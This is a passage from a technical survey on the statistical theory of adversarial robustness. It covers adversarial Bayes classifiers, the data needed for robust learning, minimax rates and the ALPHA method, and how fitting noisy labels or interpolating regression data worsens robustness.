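The Gaussian calculations rely on a result for inputs on a line. Frank proves that if such inputs have a density, every adversarial Bayes classifier is equivalent to one whose positive and negative intervals are all longer than 2r. The points where the label switches are then far enough apart that one can solve for the best position of each separately. Comparing the robust errors of the resulting candidates identifies all the best classifiers.

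The method also shows how the best classifier simplifies as r grows. If the inputs fill an interval and their labels are uncertain almost everywhere, neither the number of positive intervals nor the number of negative intervals within reach of the data can increase with r. The oscillating example is an extreme case, since all 40 of its stripes have disappeared at r = 0.1.

In more than one dimension, the boundary can be too irregular for an equivalent method. Bungert and colleagues place four inputs in the plane at (r, r), (−r, −r), (r, −r) and (−r, r), and label the first two +1 and the others −1. Their adversary can move inputs by any distance less than r, so a classifier has robust error 0 if it labels the disc of radius r around each input correctly. Neighbouring discs touch, so the boundary must pass through the gap in the middle, where the largest disc that fits has radius about 0.41r.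 Any best classifier's boundary therefore has a point that discs of radius r cannot touch from both sides without crossing it. On a line, there is always a best classifier with that much room on both sides of each point where its label changes.

However, Bungert and colleagues show that a best classifier can have a smooth boundary. They take a best classifier, shrink its positive region by r, and then expand it by r, which removes thin parts. Expanding first and then shrinking fills narrow gaps instead. Every region between the two results is also optimal, and at least one has a boundary whose direction changes continuously, by at most a constant times t^(1/3) over a short distance t. They leave open whether a smoother choice always exists.

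The test on the moved data works in any dimension if one can find an optimal attack. For two equally likely Gaussians with the same variance in every direction, shifting each class by r towards the other is again optimal as long as r is less than half the distance between the means. The ties then lie on a plane, which has probability zero, so convex losses are adversarially consistent there too. For less symmetric data, finding an optimal attack may be hard, and Frank calls finding a general method for more than one dimension an open problem.

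### Small perturbations

As r shrinks, the robust error approaches the ordinary error, so these difficulties might disappear. *Gamma-convergence of a nonlocal perimeter arising in adversarial machine learning* (2022) proved, under some regularity conditions, that some sequence of adversarial Bayes classifiers then converges to a Bayes classifier, in the sense that the volume on which they disagree tends to zero. If there are several Bayes classifiers, the limit is one with the smallest boundary, weighted by the density of the data.

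Convergence in volume still allows a tiny region of wrong labels far from the correct boundary. Morris and Murray (2024), in *Uniform Convergence of Adversarially Robust Classifiers*, ruled this out when both classes have continuous, bounded densities and p₊ − p₋ has a nonzero slope wherever it equals 0. They use the Hausdorff distance, which is the largest distance from a point in either region to the nearest point of the other. On any bounded part of the space, the Hausdorff distance between the positive regions of the adversarial Bayes classifier and the Bayes classifier tends to zero as r does.

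The proof considers a ball in which −1 is the more probable label by a clear margin. Suppose a best classifier labels some points in this ball +1. Changing them to −1 lowers the ordinary error in proportion to their volume, while the new boundary around the ball adds robust error of order r at most. The volume of these positive points must therefore be of order r. Repeating the argument on smaller balls inside the first reduces the bound to order r², then r³ and so on. After d repetitions in d dimensions, the positive points and everything within r of them have a total volume of order rᵈ⁺¹. But the region within r of a single positive point has volume proportional to rᵈ, which exceeds that bound when r is small, so the smallest ball contains no positive points.

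This argument gives a slow rate of convergence, bounding the distance by a term of order r^(1/(d+2)). In ten dimensions, halving the bound requires reducing r by a factor of 4,096. Morris and Murray expect the true distance to be of order r. The Gaussians with equal means are consistent with this, since their boundary moves by about 1.67r for small r. If the Bayes classifier is not unique, the theorem still confines the limiting boundary to the region between the smallest and the largest Bayes classifier.

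An adversarial Bayes classifier can be close to the Bayes classifier without being unique. In the step example, every best classifier that switches once does so within r of 0, but uniqueness fails for every r above 0. This example does not meet Morris and Murray's assumptions because its densities jump at 0. Frank hopes that for sufficiently regular distributions with a unique Bayes classifier, uniqueness up to degeneracy holds once r is small enough, but nobody has proved this in general.

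## How many examples robustness needs (2018–2026)

Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri's theorems guarantee robustness only beyond some unknown sample size, and the theory of surrogate losses assumes unlimited data, so neither can be used to work out how many examples to collect. Even without an adversary, no rate of convergence holds for every distribution, so calculating that number requires further assumptions about the data.

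### One example for accuracy, many for robustness

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied two equally likely Gaussian classes in d dimensions, with means θ and −θ. The learner does not know θ. Its length is √d, so a typical coordinate is about 1 in size. The noise in each coordinate has standard deviation σ, a small constant times d^(1/4).

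A single labelled example (x, y) is enough for 99 per cent accuracy. The classifier predicts the sign of the inner product between a new input and y·x. Each coordinate of y·x is a poor estimate of the same coordinate of θ, but the small correlations add up over d coordinates.

Suppose the adversary can change every coordinate by up to r. For r up to ¼, averaging y·x over n examples gives a robust error of at most 1 per cent once n is of order r²√d. With fewer than a constant times r²√d/log d examples, every learning method has an expected robust error of almost ½. For a fixed r, quadrupling the dimension therefore roughly doubles the number of examples needed for robustness, while one example is still enough for accuracy.

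The lower bound holds because a small sample gives little information about θ. Suppose θ is drawn from a standard Gaussian. After n examples, the best estimate of each coordinate of θ typically has size only √n/σ. If r exceeds the size of all d estimates, the adversary can subtract them from every positive input and add them to every negative one, which cancels everything the learner knows about the classes. A classifier that uses the true θ can still be robust, because a perturbation with r = ¼ removes at most a quarter of the gap between the classes.

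The extra data is not always necessary. In a second model, each coordinate is −1 or +1 and matches the pattern of its class slightly more than half the time. Linear classifiers again need many more examples for robustness than for accuracy. But rounding every coordinate to the nearer of −1 and +1 undoes any change smaller than 1, so one example is enough for both accuracy and robustness. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that MNIST is easier than CIFAR-10 because most of its pixels are nearly black or white and can be rounded the same way.

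On CIFAR-10, they trained a network that fitted the whole training set even under attack. On test images, its accuracy was 87 per cent without an attack and 47 per cent under attack. A shortage of data would produce this gap, but so would limited network size, which Li and colleagues later proposed as the cause.

### Attacks fixed in advance

The first rates for non-parametric classifiers concerned a weaker adversary. *Predictive Power of Nearest Neighbors Algorithm under Random Perturbation* (Xing, Song and Cheng, 2020) mainly studied inputs moved a distance r in a random direction. It also considered an attack that uses the true label probability η but not the training sample or the classifier. If η(x) exceeds ½, this attack moves x to the point within r where η is lowest, and otherwise to the point where η is highest.

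For a smooth η, nearest neighbours with a well-chosen k have an excess error over the Bayes classifier of the order of the larger of n^(−4/(d+4)) and r². This holds for both random and deliberate perturbations, although the constant in the formula is 2d times as large for deliberate ones. Adding the same random noise to the training inputs does not help when r is small.

An adversary who knows the label does much more damage than a fixed attack. In the earlier example of uniform inputs with η(x) = x, the Bayes classifier switches at ½. Let r = 0.05. The fixed attack pushes every input within 0.05 of ½ across the boundary, whatever its label, so it corrects nearly as many errors as it causes. It raises the error by 2r², or half a percentage point. An adversary who knows the label moves only the correctly classified inputs, which raises the error by r + r², or 5.25 points. A fixed attack also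 cannot exploit the small patches of wrong labels that a particular training sample produces.

Xing and colleagues used their analysis of random movement to study a shortcut that relabels each training point by a vote of its neighbours, then classifies a new point x by its single nearest neighbour. The vote is therefore taken around the nearest training point instead of around x. With n training points in d dimensions, these two points are typically about n^(−1/d) apart, and the ordinary excess error is of order n^(−2/d). In ten dimensions, halving that error takes 32 times as much data, versus about 11 times for an ordinary vote.

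### Regression under attack

In regression, the learner predicts a number instead of a label. Peng and Yang (2024), in *Minimax rates of convergence for nonparametric regression under adversarial attacks*, measured the largest error anywhere in the input space. They proved that the best rate under attack is the rate without an attack plus the most that any function under consideration can change within the adversary's reach.

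If the learner knows the true function f and receives a perturbed input x′, the best prediction is halfway between the highest and lowest values of f at the points where the adversary could have started. The worst error is half the difference between those values. A learner who does not know f can estimate it by an ordinary method and use the same midpoint of the estimate, which adds at most the estimation error.

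Peng and Yang (2025), in *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression*, extended the result to average errors. For a function with smoothness β, the best average absolute error is of order

n^(−β/(2β+d)) + r^min(1, β).

Smoothness β = 1 means that f has a bounded slope. With β = 1, d = 10 and a million examples, the two error terms are equal at r ≈ 0.32, ignoring constants, so weaker attacks do not change the order of the error. The estimator divides the space into cells, which must be at least about r wide, and fits a polynomial in each. A version that does not need β or r as inputs increases the error by at most a logarithmic factor.

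### Excess error and the inputs near the boundary

Classification is more sensitive to perturbations, because a tiny movement across the decision boundary changes the answer completely. In November 2026, Zhang and colleagues derived the best rates for classification against an adversary who knows both the classifier and the label. They measure excess robust error relative to the ordinary Bayes error, whereas Frank measures it relative to the lowest possible robust error.

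Their starting point is an inequality that holds for every classifier f and every distribution. Let E₀(f) be the ordinary excess error, Eᵣ(f) the excess robust error, and Bᵣ(f) the probability that f gives both labels to points within r of a random input. Then

½·[E₀(f) + Bᵣ(f)] ≤ Eᵣ(f) ≤ E₀(f) + Bᵣ(f).

The proof considers one input x at a time. If f gives a single label throughout the ball of radius r around x, the adversary cannot change the prediction, so the excess error at x is the same as without an adversary. If f gives both labels in the ball, the adversary can always cause an error, so f's adversarial error at x is 1. The Bayes classifier's ordinary error at x is ½ − |η(x) − ½|, so the excess is ½ + |η(x) − ½|, which lies between ½ and 1.

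Bᵣ counts inputs near the boundary whether or not f labels them correctly, so it depends only on the boundary's position and the distribution of the inputs. In the example with η(x) = x and r = 0.05, the Bayes classifier has E₀ = 0 and Bᵣ = 0.1, and its excess robust error of 0.0525 lies between 0.05 and 0.1. The inequality reduces the problem to bounding how many inputs lie near the boundary of a learned classifier.

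### Smoothness, margin and density

Three assumptions make such a bound possible. The first is that η has smoothness β. For β up to 1, this means that moving a distance t along any coordinate changes η by at most L·t^β, for a constant L. Smoothness ½ allows η to change as abruptly as a square root does near 0, and values above 1 also restrict the derivatives of η. The 40 stripes of the oscillating example require a slope of about 63 at r = 0.1, and the slope grows without limit as r shrinks, so no fixed L works for every r.

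The second assumption limits how many inputs have nearly balanced labels. The distribution has margin exponent α if

P(|η(X) − ½| ≤ t) ≤ C·t^α for every t > 0.

For inputs uniform on [0, 1], η(x) = x has α = 1. The function η(x) = ½ + 2(x − ½)·|x − ½|, which is flatter near x = ½, has α = ½. At t = 0.01, 2 per cent of inputs fall in the nearly balanced range for the first function and 14 per cent for the second.

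The third assumption, strong density on the cube [0,1]ᵈ, rules out r-separated classes. Together, the assumptions imply that α·min(1, β) is at most 1 if η crosses ½ inside the cube. If η never crosses ½, a constant classifier is optimal at every radius.

### The best rate and its phase transition

For a learning method, take the largest expected excess robust error over all distributions that meet the assumptions. The minimax rate is the lowest value that any method can achieve for this worst case, up to constants. When η is equally smooth in every coordinate, it is

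n^(−β(1+α)/(2β+d)) + ψ(r).

The first term is the ordinary rate for non-parametric classification, which comes from having a finite sample. The second is the cost of the attack:

| Condition | ψ(r) |
|---|---|
| αβ < 1 | r^(β(1+α)/(β+1)) |
| αβ = 1 and β > 1 | r·log(e/r) |
| αβ > 1, or αβ = 1 and β ≤ 1 | r |

Suppose β = 1, α = ½ and d = 10. The statistical term is then n^(−1/8), so halving it takes 2⁸ = 256 times the data. The attack term is r^(3/4), which halves when r shrinks by a factor of about 2.5. Under the fixed attack of Xing and colleagues, the attack term would be only r^(3/2). Ignoring constants, the statistical term and the r^(3/4) attack term are equal at r = n^(−1/6), which is 0.1 for a million examples. If r is larger than this, more data hardly lowers the bound, and if r is smaller, the bound is of the same order as without an attack.

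The phase transition at αβ = 1 depends on how intricate the boundary can be. When αβ < 1, η can cross ½ more and more often at finer scales, and the error an attack adds shrinks more slowly than r. When αβ > 1, the size of the boundary is limited, and the added error is proportional to r.

Zhang and colleagues also let the smoothness differ between features. The statistical term then depends on the harmonic mean of the smoothness values, but the attack term depends only on the smallest. With two features, smoothness ½ in both and α = 1, the rate is n^(−1/3) + r^(2/3). Raising the smoothness of the second feature to 1 improves the statistical term to n^(−2/5). The attack term stays the same because the adversary can still attack along the first feature, where the smoothness is still ½.

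In the worst case, the attack term remains in the excess even if the learner knows the distribution. The rate therefore does not determine how fast a method approaches the best robust classifier at a fixed r. Once the statistical term is small, a method can meet the bound while staying a constant multiple of ψ(r) above the Bayes error, so meeting the bound is a weaker guarantee than r-consistency.

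The statistical term also makes the theory unusable for raw images. With β = 1, α = ½ and 3,072 pixel values, halving that term would take about 10⁶¹⁷ times as much data. Any useful guarantee for images has to rely on structure that is incompatible with a density spread over the whole cube.

### Follow an oscillation or ignore it

The attack term is unavoidable because η can oscillate narrowly around ½. Consider an interval at least r long in which η is above ½ by about h^β on one stretch of length h, and below ½ by the same amount on another. A classifier has two options:

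- It can give one label to the whole interval. It is then wrong on one of the stretches, which costs ordinary accuracy of order h · h^β = h^(β+1).
- It can switch labels somewhere in the interval. Inputs near the switch then become vulnerable, which costs robustness of order r.

Either way, the loss from each oscillation is at least of order min(h^(β+1), r). The worst oscillations are those for which both options give the same loss, so h = r^(1/(β+1)). The margin condition allows at most a share h^(αβ) of the inputs to have η within about h^β of ½, which leaves room for roughly h^(αβ−1) oscillations. Multiplying that number by r gives the attack term for αβ < 1.

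For example, with β = 1, α = ½ and r = 0.0001, each oscillation is about 0.01 wide and about 0.01 high. Ten of them fit, and together they occupy a tenth of the interval from 0 to 1. Each adds a loss of about 0.0001 whatever the classifier does, so the total is 0.001, which equals r^(3/4). At αβ = 1 with β > 1, there is room for only one oscillation at each scale, but the losses add up over about log(1/r) scales, which produces the logarithm.

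This argument also explains how to build a classifier that attains the rate. It divides the cube into cells with sides of length h, fits a polynomial to the labels in each cell and predicts the more probable label according to the fit. For αβ < 1 and β ≤ 1, its excess robust error is of order

h^(β(1+α)) + (nhᵈ)^(−(1+α)/2) + r·h^(αβ−1),

provided that h is at least n^(−1/(2β+d)) and at least r. The first term comes from details of η that the cells blur, the second from label noise, and the third from inputs near the boundary. The best h is the larger of n^(−1/(2β+d)) and r^(1/(β+1)). At r = 0.0001 and β = 1, the second value is 0.01, whereas regression needs cells only about 0.0001 wide. The larger cells blur the oscillations that are not worth following.

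These rates leave out constants, which can matter a lot. With a million examples in ten dimensions and β = 1, the formula gives cells with sides of about 0.32. That makes about 100,000 cells with an average of ten examples each, too few to determine a linear fit in ten variables, which has eleven coefficients.

### The price of keeping the best ordinary accuracy

The larger cells reduce ordinary accuracy. Zhang and colleagues calculated how much robustness a method must give up to keep its ordinary excess error within a budget b on every distribution in the class. Their result assumes that the smallest smoothness value is at most 1, that its product with α is below 1, and that b is at least of the order of the best ordinary rate.

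For β = 1 and α = ½, the attack term depends on the budget as follows:

- r^(1/2) if b is at most r^(3/2);
- r·b^(−1/3) if b lies between r^(3/2) and r^(3/4);
- r^(3/4) if b is larger.

At r = 0.001, again without constants, this gives the following values:

| Ordinary excess error allowed | Attack term |
|---|---|
| 0.00003 or less | 0.032 |
| 0.0001 | 0.022 |
| 0.001 | 0.010 |
| 0.0056 or more | 0.0056 |

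When d = 1 and r = n^(−1/2), the best ordinary rate is n^(−1/2), and a method with no budget can reach an excess robust error of order n^(−3/8). A method that keeps the best ordinary rate has a budget of order n^(−1/2), which falls in the middle range, so its excess robust error is of order n^(−1/2) · n^(1/6) = n^(−1/3).

For a million examples, r is 0.001. To keep its ordinary accuracy, the method must use cells about 0.01 wide and follow about ten oscillations. Each oscillation exposes inputs with a probability of about 0.001, so the robust rate is 0.01. Without the accuracy requirement, the method could use cells about 0.03 wide and follow only five or six oscillations, which lowers the rate to 0.0056. Both errors tend to zero, and their ratio, n^(1/24), grows slowly, reaching 2 at about 17 million examples.

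The conflict between accuracy and robustness is a worst-case result and does not arise for every distribution. For η(x) = x with uniform inputs, the classifier that switches at ½ has both the lowest ordinary error and, at small r, the lowest robust error. In a simulation with 3,000 examples and an η with two narrow dips, the excess robust error stayed nearly constant for small budgets, fell over a middle range and then levelled off, as predicted.

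### ALPHA

The best cell size depends on the smoothness of η, which a user does not know. Zhang and colleagues therefore propose ALPHA, short for adversarial local polynomial classification with holdout aggregation, which chooses the cells from the data:

1. Set aside about n/log n of the n examples for validation.
2. On the other examples, fit a local polynomial classifier for every grid whose cells have sides of 1, ½, ¼ and so on, down to r. The sides may differ between features.
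3. Choose the grid with the fewest robust errors on the validation examples at radius r.
4. Repeat with new random splits and take a majority vote.

ALPHA provably attains the minimax rate without being given β or α, as long as α times the mean smoothness is below d, but it must be given r. Choosing the grids by robust error is essential. In a simulation with 400 examples, choosing them by ordinary error left many more inputs near the boundary at large radii, while ALPHA's ordinary excess error was only modestly higher.

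The number of possible grids grows as (log n)^d, where d is the number of features, so the method suits data with few features. Zhang and colleagues tested it on 569 breast tumours, of which 212 were malignant. They used three measurements of the cell nuclei and replaced each value by its rank among the training cases, scaled from 0 to 1. A shift of 0.08 in one feature therefore moves a case past 8 per cent of the training cases. At a radius of 0.08, there are about 60 grids to compare.

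They compared ALPHA with pruned nearest neighbours, Robust 1-NN and two ways of training neural networks, PGD adversarial training and TRADES. PGD adversarial training searches for the worst perturbation by repeated gradient steps. TRADES minimises the ordinary loss plus a penalty on how much the prediction can change within the ball. They trained all five methods for r = 0.08. The table gives the test error averaged over 17 attack radii from 0 to 0.08 and 100 random splits, and the corresponding number of errors in a test set of 114 cases.

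| Method | Mean test error | Errors per 114 cases |
|---|---|---|
| ALPHA | 0.0635 | 7.2 |
| PGD adversarial training | 0.0679 | 7.7 |
| TRADES | 0.0701 | 8.0 |
| Pruned nearest neighbours | 0.0892 | 10.2 |
| Robust 1-NN | 0.0961 | 11.0 |

ALPHA's lead over PGD adversarial training is half a case per test set, and it comes from the larger radii. Its lead over the two nearest-neighbour methods is clearer, at about three or four cases, and holds at every radius. One small dataset with three features is weak evidence about other data. The mean over radii also includes accuracy under attacks much weaker than the one the methods were trained for.

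In simulations with two features and 200 to 600 examples, ALPHA had a lower robust error than the other four methods at small and moderate radii. The label probability was rough in one feature and smooth in the other, which favours a method that can choose a different cell width for each feature.

### Linear classifiers need far less data

Restricting the classifier to a linear boundary removes most of the dependence on dimension. In *Consistent Adversarially Robust Linear Classification*, Dohmatob (2024) shows that the robust error of a learned linear classifier exceeds that of the best robust linear classifier by at most order √(d·log n/n). Halving this bound takes a little over four times as much data in any dimension. Without further assumptions, no method can improve on this rate by more than the logarithmic factor. Dohmatob reports faster rates from earlier work, of order d/n for Gaussian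 classes and 1/n for well-separated ones.

The robust error of a linear classifier is easy to compute. If its weight vector w is scaled to length 1 in the Euclidean case, the adversary succeeds on an example (x, y) exactly when y·(w·x) is at most r, since Dohmatob counts a tie as a success. The number of such examples jumps as w changes, so the method replaces the jump at r with a smooth slope of width h and minimises the resulting loss. Because h shrinks as the sample grows, the loss is not fixed, so the earlier finding that no fixed continuous loss is adversarially consistent for linear functions in the plane does not apply. In an experiment with two Gaussian classes of unequal spread in the two directions, a shrinking width reached the lowest robust error, but a constant width of 1 did not.

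Dohmatob assumes that the inputs of each class have a density, or satisfy a slightly weaker condition, so that few examples fall on the smoothed slope. Only the smoothing requires this assumption, because minimising the actual number of robust errors would give the same rate on every distribution if it could be done efficiently. The smoothed problem is also not convex, so the algorithm is guaranteed to find only a point where the gradient is zero, whereas the theorem concerns the global minimum. The two coincided in all of Dohmatob's experiments.

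The faster rate does not indicate how good the best linear classifier is. In the earlier example of two Gaussian classes with equal means, the best linear classifier, which switches labels only once, has an ordinary error of 0.42, compared with 0.34 for the Bayes classifier. A linear classifier cannot close that gap with more data, but a non-parametric method can.

Lange and Vasilyan (2025), in *Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals*, use a different benchmark, the ordinary error of the best linear classifier. They make no assumption about the labels, but they require the inputs to have a log-concave distribution (such as a Gaussian or a uniform distribution on a convex region), scaled to variance 1 in every direction, with tails no heavier than a Gaussian's. For a target accuracy ε, their algorithm finds a classifier whose ordinary error exceeds the benchmark by at most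 order ε. The probability Bᵣ that an input lies near this classifier's boundary is of order r + ε, so its robust error exceeds the benchmark by at most order r + ε.

The term proportional to r is natural for a flat boundary because, under these assumptions, a strip of width 2r around any plane contains at most a fraction 2r of the inputs. Even the best linear classifier therefore has a Bᵣ of up to 2r. The guarantee is uninformative when r is large, whereas Dohmatob's bound holds at every radius. A log-concave density also has no gaps, which rules out classes separated by empty space. Dohmatob's condition allows such classes, and the best robust linear classifier can have zero robust error on them.

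## What fitting the training data exactly does to robustness (2020–2026)

ALPHA and the other methods that attain the best robust rates average over many labels, so their predictions differ from some of the training labels. Large neural networks often fit every example exactly, including the mislabelled ones, which statisticians call interpolation. Interpolation can leave the ordinary error almost unchanged, an effect called benign overfitting. It can reduce robustness much more, because an adversary can move inputs to places where the network has learned a wrong label.

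### How one wrong label affects its neighbours

Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, describe a classifier that repeats the wrong label at each mislabelled training input and gives the correct label everywhere else, so it fits the training data exactly. If the inputs have a density, its ordinary error is 0, but every input within r of a mislabelled example is vulnerable.

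Suppose the inputs are uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, the correct label is always +1, and each training label is wrong with probability q. Apart from inputs near the two ends, a training example is both mislabelled and within r of a given input with probability 2rq. After n examples, the expected share of vulnerable inputs is therefore

1 − (1 − 2rq)ⁿ ≈ 1 − e^(−2rqn).

With r = 0.01 and 10 per cent label noise, this gives:

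| Training examples | Inputs within r of a mislabelled one | Ordinary error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 18% | 0 |
| 500 | 63% | 0 |
| 1,000 | 86% | 0 |
| 3,000 | 99.8% | 0 |

Here and in the two theorems below, the error is measured against the correct labels. No classifier that fits these data exactly can have a lower robust error, since all of them give the wrong answer at the same points. With only 1 per cent label noise, the error still reaches the same share, but it takes ten times as many examples.

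The dimension matters much more. If the adversary can change each of d coordinates by up to r, (2r)ᵈ replaces 2r in the formula. In ten dimensions, it takes about 10¹⁸ examples to make 63 per cent of inputs vulnerable, compared with 500 in one dimension.

### Theorems for every interpolating classifier

Sanyal and colleagues proved a similar result for more general data. Suppose k balls of radius r/2 together contain a share c₁ of the inputs, each ball has probability at least c₂/k, and all inputs in a ball have the same correct label. If

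n ≥ (k/(q·c₂))·log(k/δ),

then with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier that fits the n examples exactly has robust error at least c₁. For this n, each ball has a chance of at most δ/k of receiving no mislabelled example, so all the balls probably receive one. Any two points in a ball are at most r apart, so a single mislabelled example makes the whole ball vulnerable. If 100 equally likely balls contain all the data and 1 per cent of labels are wrong, about 92,000 examples make every input vulnerable with 99 per cent probability.

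Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, object that real datasets may not contain such balls. Their own theorem needs only a bounded region C that N balls of radius r/2 can cover. Write P(C) for the probability of the region. If

n ≥ (8N/(q·P(C)))·log(2N/δ),

then with probability at least 1 − δ, every interpolating classifier has robust error at least P(C)/4. One of the two classes accounts for at least half of P(C). Ignoring the balls that contain very little of that class loses at most half of its share, which leaves a quarter of P(C). Each remaining ball probably contains a mislabelled example of that class. The theorem requires neither a density nor a gap between the classes.

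However, N usually grows exponentially with the dimension. For MNIST images at r = 0.2, Paleka and Sanyal estimate that about 10⁷⁸⁴ samples are required. Cubes with sides of 0.2 would cover the space with only 5⁷⁸⁴ pieces, or about 10⁵⁴⁸, but that number is also infeasibly large.

A better proof could not remove this requirement for all distributions. Paleka and Sanyal take inputs spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1 in d dimensions and an adversary with r below ¼. They prove that some classifier can fit 1.01ᵈ noisy examples exactly while its robust error tends to 0 as d grows. For d = 3,072, that is about 19 trillion examples. Even with that many, the neighbourhoods of the mislabelled points cover almost none of the sphere.

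Far fewer examples are enough when the inputs are densely clustered. If a tenth of the inputs lie in one cube with sides of length r, a single ball covers them. With 10 per cent label noise, about 4,200 examples then guarantee a robust error of at least 2.5 per cent in any dimension.

### Networks spread wrong labels further than they must

Real networks become vulnerable with far fewer examples than these theorems require. Sanyal and colleagues made 4,000 training examples by adding Gaussian noise to every pixel of one image of a 0 and one of a 1. They then flipped some of the labels and trained a network. When the pixel noise had variance 1, the network fitted all the labels, and over a range of label noise its robust error rose sharply while its ordinary test error stayed near 0. When the pixel noise was small, the examples of each class were nearly identical, so the network could not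 fit the wrong labels and both errors stayed low.

Closeness to mislabelled images cannot explain the effect on CIFAR-10. Yang and colleagues found that differently labelled images in that dataset were more than twice the usual attack radius apart, even when labels were assigned at random. A network that was wrong only at mislabelled training images would therefore lose no robust accuracy on the test images. If label noise makes networks fragile on CIFAR-10, they must be extending the wrong labels well beyond the mislabelled images.

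Paleka and Sanyal illustrate how this could happen with inputs on a line in the plane. One family of classifiers can fit a mislabelled point by changing the label on a tiny interval around it. Another must use a T-shaped region, whose narrow stem touches the line at the mislabelled point and whose wide bar lies just above the line. Both families have low ordinary error, but in the second an adversary can push many inputs up into the bar. With a number of examples proportional to 1/q, the first family can keep the expected robust error at order r, while in the second it is at least a constant. Paleka and Sanyal conjecture that networks with one hidden layer behave like the second family and become vulnerable after a number of examples polynomial in the dimension and the number of neurons.

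Robustness also depends on the kind of label noise. Paleka and Sanyal trained networks to fit versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 that human annotators had relabelled, with about 9 and 40 per cent of labels wrong. Networks that fitted random errors at the same rates were less robust than those that fitted the human errors. On CIFAR-10, the network that fitted the human errors was almost as robust as one trained on the original labels.

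A likely reason is that people mostly mislabel unusual images. Suppose half of the data fall into a few common groups and half into very many rare ones. If all the wrong labels are in the rare groups, fitting them affects few new inputs, because most new inputs from the rare half belong to groups absent from the training sample. Random errors also fall in the common groups, where each one can affect many inputs. The mislabelled CIFAR-10 images were less typical of their classes than average, as measured by how much a network's performance on an image depends on having trained on it.

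### The cost of interpolation in regression

In *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, Peng and Yang (2026) calculate how much interpolation worsens the best possible error in regression. They assume a strong density, a true function of smoothness β and Gaussian noise in the training values, and consider every method whose predictions are within some tolerance of all n training values. Without an adversary, even methods that interpolate exactly can achieve the best rate for the squared error, n^(−2β/(2β+d)).

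Under attack, if the tolerance is at most a constant multiple of the noise's standard deviation, the best rate becomes

r^(2·min(1,β)) + n^(−2β/(2β+d)) + n·rᵈ

as long as n·rᵈ is small. Only the last term comes from interpolation. The chance that some training input lies within r of a new input is of order n·rᵈ. If one does, the adversary can move the new input there, where the prediction includes that example's noise.

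In one dimension, this term makes interpolating methods extremely sensitive to attack. With β = 1 and a million examples, the ordinary squared error is of order 10⁻⁴. Ignoring constants, an attack raises this order for the best unrestricted method only when r exceeds 0.01, whereas r = 10⁻¹⁰ is enough for an interpolating method. At r = 10⁻⁶, the interpolating method's error no longer shrinks with more data. In ten dimensions, training inputs are farther apart, so the thresholds differ little, at about 0.32 without interpolation and 0.2 with it.

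Once r is well above n^(−1/d), the error grows like log(n·rᵈ). More data then makes an interpolating method worse, since more noisy examples come within the adversary's reach and the largest of their errors grows. Peng and Yang call this the "curse of sample size". Always predicting 0 would eventually do better, because its error stays bounded.

Fitting the data loosely avoids the problem. If the tolerance is a large enough multiple of √(log n), the interpolation term is no larger than the ordinary error. But such a tolerance hardly restricts the method, because the largest of a million Gaussian errors is only about five standard deviations.

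Peng and Yang simulated data with inputs between −2 and 2, the function x³ − x and noise with variance 0.5. The table gives the median squared error over 100 repetitions with 80 training examples.

| Method | Fit to training data | r = 0 | r = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local polynomial | Smooths the noise | 0.072 | 0.158 |
| Same, moved to within 0.3 of each training value | Close | 0.072 | 0.489 |
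| Local polynomial with a singular kernel | Exact | 0.093 | 0.827 |
| Single nearest neighbour | Exact | 0.534 | 0.959 |
| Two-layer network with the smallest weights | Exact | 0.823 | 2.639 |

The singular kernel gives each training example unlimited weight at its own position, so the prediction matches every training value exactly but returns to a local average a short distance away. Without an attack, the singular kernel is almost as accurate as ordinary smoothing, but under attack at r = 0.05 its error is five times as large. On another function at r = 0.1, increasing the sample from 80 to 300 examples lowered the error of ordinary smoothing from 0.191 to 0.121 but raised the singular kernel's error from 1.233 to 2.246.

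Peng and Yang also trained a network to predict the fuel consumption of cars from their weight and horsepower. Between epochs 30 and 1,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), its ordinary error rose by 14 per cent, and its error at r = 0.1 more than doubled, from 1.313 to 3.042. When the network used all seven predictors, the relative increase was smaller, as the theory suggests.

They conclude that no change of architecture can make interpolating networks optimally robust. This follows for noisy data in a fixed number of dimensions, but we can infer little from it about images. The interpolation term disappears if the training values contain no noise, and it is tiny when n·rᵈ is tiny.

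In *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (2024), Hao and Zhang study linear regression and allow the dimension to be large. They show that fitting noise can make the error under attack grow without limit, even if the true model is robust and the ordinary error tends to 0. Their result concerns the interpolating solution with the smallest weights, whereas Peng and Yang's lower bound covers every interpolating method.

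### Very wide networks and early stopping

In the neural tangent kernel (NTK) regime, a network is so wide that each weight barely changes during training, so it behaves like a kernel method with a fixed kernel. Hou, Peng and Yang (2026) use this in *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* to track a network's robustness throughout ordinary training, without adversarial examples.

They assume a true function of smoothness s > d/2, where s measures smoothness in an average sense. If training stops at time n^((d+1)/(2s+d)), the expected squared error under attack is of order

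n^(−2s/(2s+d)) + r^(2·min(1,s)),

which is the best possible rate. Stopping early works because the network learns the broad shape of the function before it learns the noise in individual examples. The stopping time does not depend on r, so one network attains the best rate at every radius. It does depend on s, which a user would have to estimate.

If training continues indefinitely, the network becomes the smoothest function, as measured by its kernel, that fits every training value. Its error under attack is at least of order log(n·rᵈ) when n·rᵈ grows without limit. Hou and colleagues prove that this lower bound holds after time n^(1+6/d). In one dimension with s = 1 and a million examples, the recommended stopping time is 10⁴, while the lower bound is proved only after 10⁴², ignoring constants. The theorem therefore doesn't establish when the damage begins in practice.

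Their simulations help fill this gap. The error under attack first fell and then rose as training continued, both on synthetic data in one and five dimensions and on medical data with ten features. The rise was drastic in one dimension and levelled off in the other cases. They also trained a network with 100,000 hidden units on ten examples. At the best stopping time, the network followed the true function smoothly, but by the end of training it had sharp peaks at the noisy examples.

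Averaging the final network's predictions over random perturbations of the input kept the error stable on one-dimensional data, but this defence performed poorly on the data with more features.

### How smooth an interpolating model can be

A larger model can fit the same noisy data with gentler slopes. The law of robustness mentioned earlier, which Bubeck and Sellke proved in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021), limits how gentle they can be. For inputs of typical length 1, the Lipschitz constant is at least of order √(nd/p).

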